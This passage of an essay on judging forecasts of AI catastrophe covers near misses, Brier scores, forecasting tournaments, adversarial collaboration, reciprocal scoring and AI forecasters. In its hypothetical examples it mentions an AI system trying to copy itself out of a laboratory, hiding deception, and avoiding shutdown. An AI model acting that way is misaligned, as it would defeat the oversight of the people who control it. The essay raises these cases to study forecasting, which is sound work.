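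Near misses are useful evidence because they happen more often than disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that in thirty years without an AI catastrophe, the 15 percent view implies a 60 percent chance of at least one serious near miss, and the 1 percent view implies a 10 percent chance. If there is no near miss, the evidence favours the 1 percent view by about 2.6 to 1, up from 1.16 to 1. If there is one, the evidence favours the 15 percent view by about 5 to 1, even though no catastrophe has happened.

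People will disagree about what counts as a near miss. If an airliner's main pump fails and the backup takes over, its safeguards have worked. If two airliners miss each other only because a pilot happened to look out of the window, their safeguards had already failed. The same distinction applies to an AI system that tries to copy itself out of a laboratory. If several independent controls would have stopped it, the incident is mildly reassuring about the controls, whatever it reveals about the system. If an employee noticed it by chance, thirty years without a catastrophe would be partly due to luck.

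### A 5 percent forecast that came true

Forecasters face the opposite charge from Hinton, that their estimate was too low, when something they considered unlikely happens, as it did in 2026. The Millennium Prize problems are seven hard mathematics problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved one by the beginning of 2026. Alexander reports that early that summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving another that year.

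On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem by showing that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) put it. About 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that any additional prize problem would be solved by the end of the year, Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million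 lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs by the next day.

The 5 percent forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.9025 if the event happens, but that doesn't make it wrong, just as survival wouldn't make Hinton wrong. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 5 percent to each of twenty unrelated events, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them will happen.

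When an event happens that forecasters gave a 5 percent chance, it is much stronger evidence against them than a quiet outcome would be against a 10 to 20 percent estimate of catastrophe. It favours a rival who said 50 percent by 10 to 1. If the same people also made the other forecast, which gave 10 percent to what happened, they in effect gave the two results together 5 percent of 10 percent, or one chance in 200. A rival who said 50 percent both times would be ahead by 50 to 1.

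But people are discussing this forecast because it failed. Anyone who searches through hundreds of events given a 5 percent chance will find some that happened, which is the strawberry problem again. The whole list of forecasts about AI progress is a better guide, and many of its errors are in the same direction. It also helps to know why a forecaster was wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calls his own estimate of 7 percent by December 2027 "woefully off". He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Other forecasts relied on the same belief, so its failure is a reason to revise them too.

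Whether a forecast missed can depend on what the question counted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave a 2 percent chance to AI solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027. The question required the Clay institute to accept the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. He considered 2027 practically ruled out for that reason alone, and gave 40 percent for 2030. AI has solved two of the problems, but the institute can't accept a proof from September 2026 before September 2028, so his 2 percent will probably score very well.

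Other people answering the same question seem to have interpreted it differently. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave 10 percent for 2027, which is hard to explain if they all applied the two-year rule. The forecast Alexander mentions can't have depended on that rule either, because under it 5 percent would have been absurdly high for a deadline a few months away.

The miss was about how fast AI improves, so it affects estimates of catastrophe only insofar as they depend on that speed. LEAP's experts put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. Someone who accepted those figures and thought slow and rapid progress equally likely would have started 2026 with an estimate of 3 percent. If they think the year's results in mathematics were ten times as probable if progress is rapid, their estimate should now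 be about 4.6 percent, which is half again as high but still less than half of Hinton's lower figure. The proportional increase should be larger for someone whose low estimate depends on superintelligence being a century away. Someone who already expects superintelligence soon and thinks it will be easy to control has no reason to raise their estimate.

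## What can be scored before the outcome is known?

An expert who gives AI catastrophe a 15 percent chance by 2057 has to wait thirty years for a score, and if no catastrophe occurs, the score will be weak evidence of whether the estimate was good. Governments must decide much sooner whose estimate to act on, so forecasting researchers have looked for forecasts they can grade earlier, such as those about nearer events or smaller disasters. The value of such a test depends on how closely its questions are connected to the one people care about.

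### Near-term questions

If people who forecast the next few years well also tended to agree about 2100, that would be a reason to trust their view of 2100. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allowed a test of this, because the same superforecasters and experts answered questions about both. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers reported the results in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

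Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

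If these four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But they all depended on how fast language models improved, so the true ratio is much lower, perhaps not far above the 4 to 1 that the Olympiad result gives by itself.

Superforecasters did better than the experts on green technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

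Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Forecasters can score well on such questions by expecting the world to stay much as it is, so the questions are a poor test of Hinton's estimate, where the dispute is about whether AI will cause a break from the past.

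The organisers found no link between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100. The tournament therefore doesn't show that better forecasters worry less, but it doesn't rule out a link either. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to distinguish skill from luck, and the tournament had 38 answers, only some of them about AI. The next batch of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

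Todd made a more recent comparison in October 2026, covering about 18 months and only AI. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI researchers had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. This makes the leaders' record look better than a simple count of hits and misses would, because such a count treats a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never does.

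In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel he had joined, but AI had reached 94 percent by September. He thinks he was wrong partly because he expected progress to slow halfway back to its pre-2024 pace. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion in July.

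Todd graded his own forecasts, on measures he chose. His list also includes what he and most other forecasters correctly expected, that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment so far. So AI has beaten expectations on tests and revenue, but not in its effect on the wider economy. Anyone who uses this record to choose between estimates of catastrophe has to decide which of these a takeover would resemble. A test score depends almost entirely on how capable the system is, but GDP also depends on how quickly everyone else adapts, and a takeover might too.

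### Smaller harms

Disasters short of catastrophe happen more often, and there are survivors to measure the damage. AIRO, the dashboard on which four AI models forecast catastrophic risks, therefore also covers cumulative harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. The Forecasting Research Institute grades these harms by severity, measured in deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in economic damage.

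That exchange rate is $2.2 million per death, so a cyberattack that cost $220 billion and killed nobody would count as much as an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. This is reasonable for measuring harm but less useful for learning about extinction. The forecasts could score well because of costly cyberattacks alone, and we would learn nothing about how often AI kills people on a large scale.

Even a perfect record of forecasting deaths from smaller AI disasters would leave a large extrapolation to catastrophe. Suppose forecasters have shown that they can estimate the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 100,000 people, and they put it at 10 percent over some period. The death of a tenth of humanity would be about 8,000 times as large. Its chance would be about 0.1 percent if the chance of a disaster is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, and about 0.001 percent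 if it is inversely proportional to the size itself. Many years of data on small disasters would help to decide between these curves, provided that the large disaster lies on the same curve as the small ones. It may not, because a machine takeover would need abilities that no system had during the earlier accidents.

Forecasts of smaller harms will still test some opinions. LEAP's experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they also gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 15 percent by 2031, which is within Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent but can be checked much sooner. Someone who thinks AI is harmless should give a far lower figure, so whether the event happens by 2031 will be at least a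 little evidence about who is right.

But people who agree about the smaller event can still disagree sharply about the larger one. LEAP's superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70 percent chance, higher than the experts did, but superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought extinction from AI was much less likely than experts did. If the smaller event happens, both groups will have been right to expect it, but that won't settle their dispute about extinction.

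### Events that would change people's minds

Researchers can ask the people who disagree which nearer events matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, interviewers first asked experts for their probability that AI will cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100. They then asked for an event, at least 10 percent likely, that would change this estimate a lot. Each expert gave one estimate assuming the event happens and another assuming it doesn't. Repeating these questions from either answer produces a tree whose branches lead to extinction or survival.

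The institute ranks events by how much information they should provide. An event that would transform someone's estimate is of little use if they are sure it won't happen. The Brier score is one way to measure this. The expert in the earlier example is at 15 percent, and would move to 9 percent if laboratories can detect deception by 2030 (a 70 percent chance) and to 29 percent if they can't. That expert's expected penalty is 0.1275 today and would average 0.1191 after the news. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce it to zero. The news therefore provides about 7 percent of the reduction that certainty would, although it could nearly double the estimate.

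Real forecasting questions were less informative than this invented example. The institute turned interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters judged how informative they were. The best question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. It was 6.3 percent as informative as knowing the outcome. The second best, at 3.6 percent, was whether by 2030 AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of 1 percent of a country's population for over a year. The best of ten popular questions on public forecasting sites scored 0.28 percent. The interviews clearly produced better questions, but even the best would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

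A warning event can also be hard to interpret. Will Aldred, a reader of the study, was surprised that experts seemed to think extinction more than twice as likely if such a warning came than if it didn't. An alarming incident would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into making it safer. Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. So one person could reasonably raise their estimate after an incident while another lowered theirs. They should say beforehand which way they would move, or each can claim afterwards that the incident supports them.

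Researchers then brought the two sides together in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work jointly to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the project, which took place in spring 2023. Eleven experts who were worried about AI spent eight weeks with eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The catastrophe they considered was roughly extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The table gives each group's median answers.

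| | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, before | 25% | 0.10% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, after | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

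The gap between the sceptics' and the worried participants' estimates of catastrophe shrank by about a fifth, but many participants who moved said that the project's arguments were not the reason. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort doesn't explain the remaining gap.

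The last three rows of the table are more informative than the first two. Both groups expected very capable AI this century and saw a substantial chance that AI would eventually do terrible harm. They disagreed about what would happen soon after very capable AI arrived. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps.

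Nearer events do little to settle such a difference. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should close about 5 percent of the gap on average. The effect is small partly because, logically, neither side can expect the answer to move its own estimate up or down on average.

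A commenter on the study thought the result should trouble people who are worried about AI. If an argument fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record, the commenter wrote, it is probably not good enough to overcome the usual doubts about long arguments. But that record is less relevant here, because superforecasters did worst on the tournament's AI questions, and the two groups did not disagree about the part that superforecasters could have learned from experience. It is also common for people in adversarial collaborations not to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

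### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Both groups in the collaboration said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. Reciprocal scoring grades forecasters on how well they predict other people's opinions. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. The predictions can be scored without waiting for the event, so the method works as easily for questions about 2100 as for questions about next week.

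Karger and colleagues use an example to explain how rewarding agreement can produce honest estimates. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. They could win by all saying zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious study. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious study, and that serious study leads everyone to the same number, they have to do it too.

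The method did well in an experiment in which 1,284 people forecast things such as oil prices, the weather and Covid-19 cases about four weeks ahead. One group could win $100 for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which took account of how people expressed their uncertainty, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching.

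Karger and colleagues also used reciprocal scoring for a question that no outcome can settle. Two teams of a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 with and without each of eleven policies and two combinations of them. The teams largely converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that the teams' recommendations hold up in hindsight. If the method can be trusted, it could help with the problem of warnings that work. With it, forecasters could estimate how much a safety measure lowers the risk from AI, even though nobody will see what would have happened without the measure.

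Some of the weaknesses have remedies. A forecaster who has read an obscure article might ignore it, assuming the other team hasn't seen it. But a large team is likely to find it. If each of 50 members has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 percent. Organisers can also discourage cheating by keeping the teams anonymous.

An error that both teams share can't be corrected this way. Suppose two teams of superforecasters had predicted each other's views on the Mathematical Olympiad in 2022. Their typical estimate was 2.3 percent, so the prize would have gone to whoever said about 2.3 percent. Somebody who privately believed 25 percent would have lost money by saying so. The experiment couldn't reveal this danger, because its questions covered subjects that the superforecasters who set the standard were good at forecasting.

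The assumption that careful people end up with the same number is also false for AI catastrophe. After eight weeks of study, one group was at 20 percent and the other at 0.12 percent. A forecaster should report about whichever figure the panel's group holds, so the organiser's choice of panel determines the answer. Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from giving their own view. Hinton's own view is above 50 percent, but he already reports a figure closer to other people's estimates, and reciprocal scoring would reward him for doing so.

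Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless want to use the method for long-range dangers, and to grade explanations and proposed safety measures as well as probabilities. They argue that even modest improvements, limited to the next one to five years, would save many lives. Their aim is sensible, but a high score for a forecast about 2100 would show that its author understands other forecasters, and it would be a mistake to report it as accuracy.

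### Automated forecasters

AI models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so they build up a record much faster than people do. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting, compares them with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Half of the test's questions are generated from data series such as share prices, where computers have an advantage. The rest come from prediction sites and often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on those too.

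The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' services, objects to this because the forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they do best in teams. The company has a commercial interest, but the objection is fair. A newer comparison suggests that the gap has closed anyway. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be luck. A year earlier, the professionals led by 20 points.

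Good Judgment's complaint about copying matters more for forecasts of catastrophe. When GPT-4.5, an older model, was given prediction-market prices, its forecasts matched them almost perfectly. A system can earn an excellent score by copying market prices, but extinction has no useful market price. A model that searches the web for the risk from AI will instead find Hinton's 10 to 20 percent and LEAP's survey. If it then gives a number somewhere among those estimates, it has mostly pooled existing opinions.

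Skill on ordinary questions also may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments license large AI models. Governments need conditional forecasts most, because they want to know what their choices would change. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

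Anyone can immediately check whether a set of forecasts is consistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of related stock market events, then calculated the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the answers. The models were often inconsistent, and more so when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question could make the inconsistency ten times worse. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have many such connections, for example between forecasts for 2030 and 2050, for takeover and extinction, and for fast and slow progress. The check is worth making because *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites earlier work in which more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. It can't replace a track record, though, since a model that gave every AI disaster a probability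 of zero would pass.

Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although their methods work well on almost every other subject. If AIRO's models are still underestimating it, their estimates of catastrophe are probably too low by their own reasoning. In September 2026 they predicted that the leading model would score 176 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, by 10 March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the upper end of its expected range, its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. That would raise AIRO's figure from just under 0.5 percent to about 0.7 percent. Anyone will be able to check the predicted score in March, but the result won't show whether the factor of 1.4 was right.
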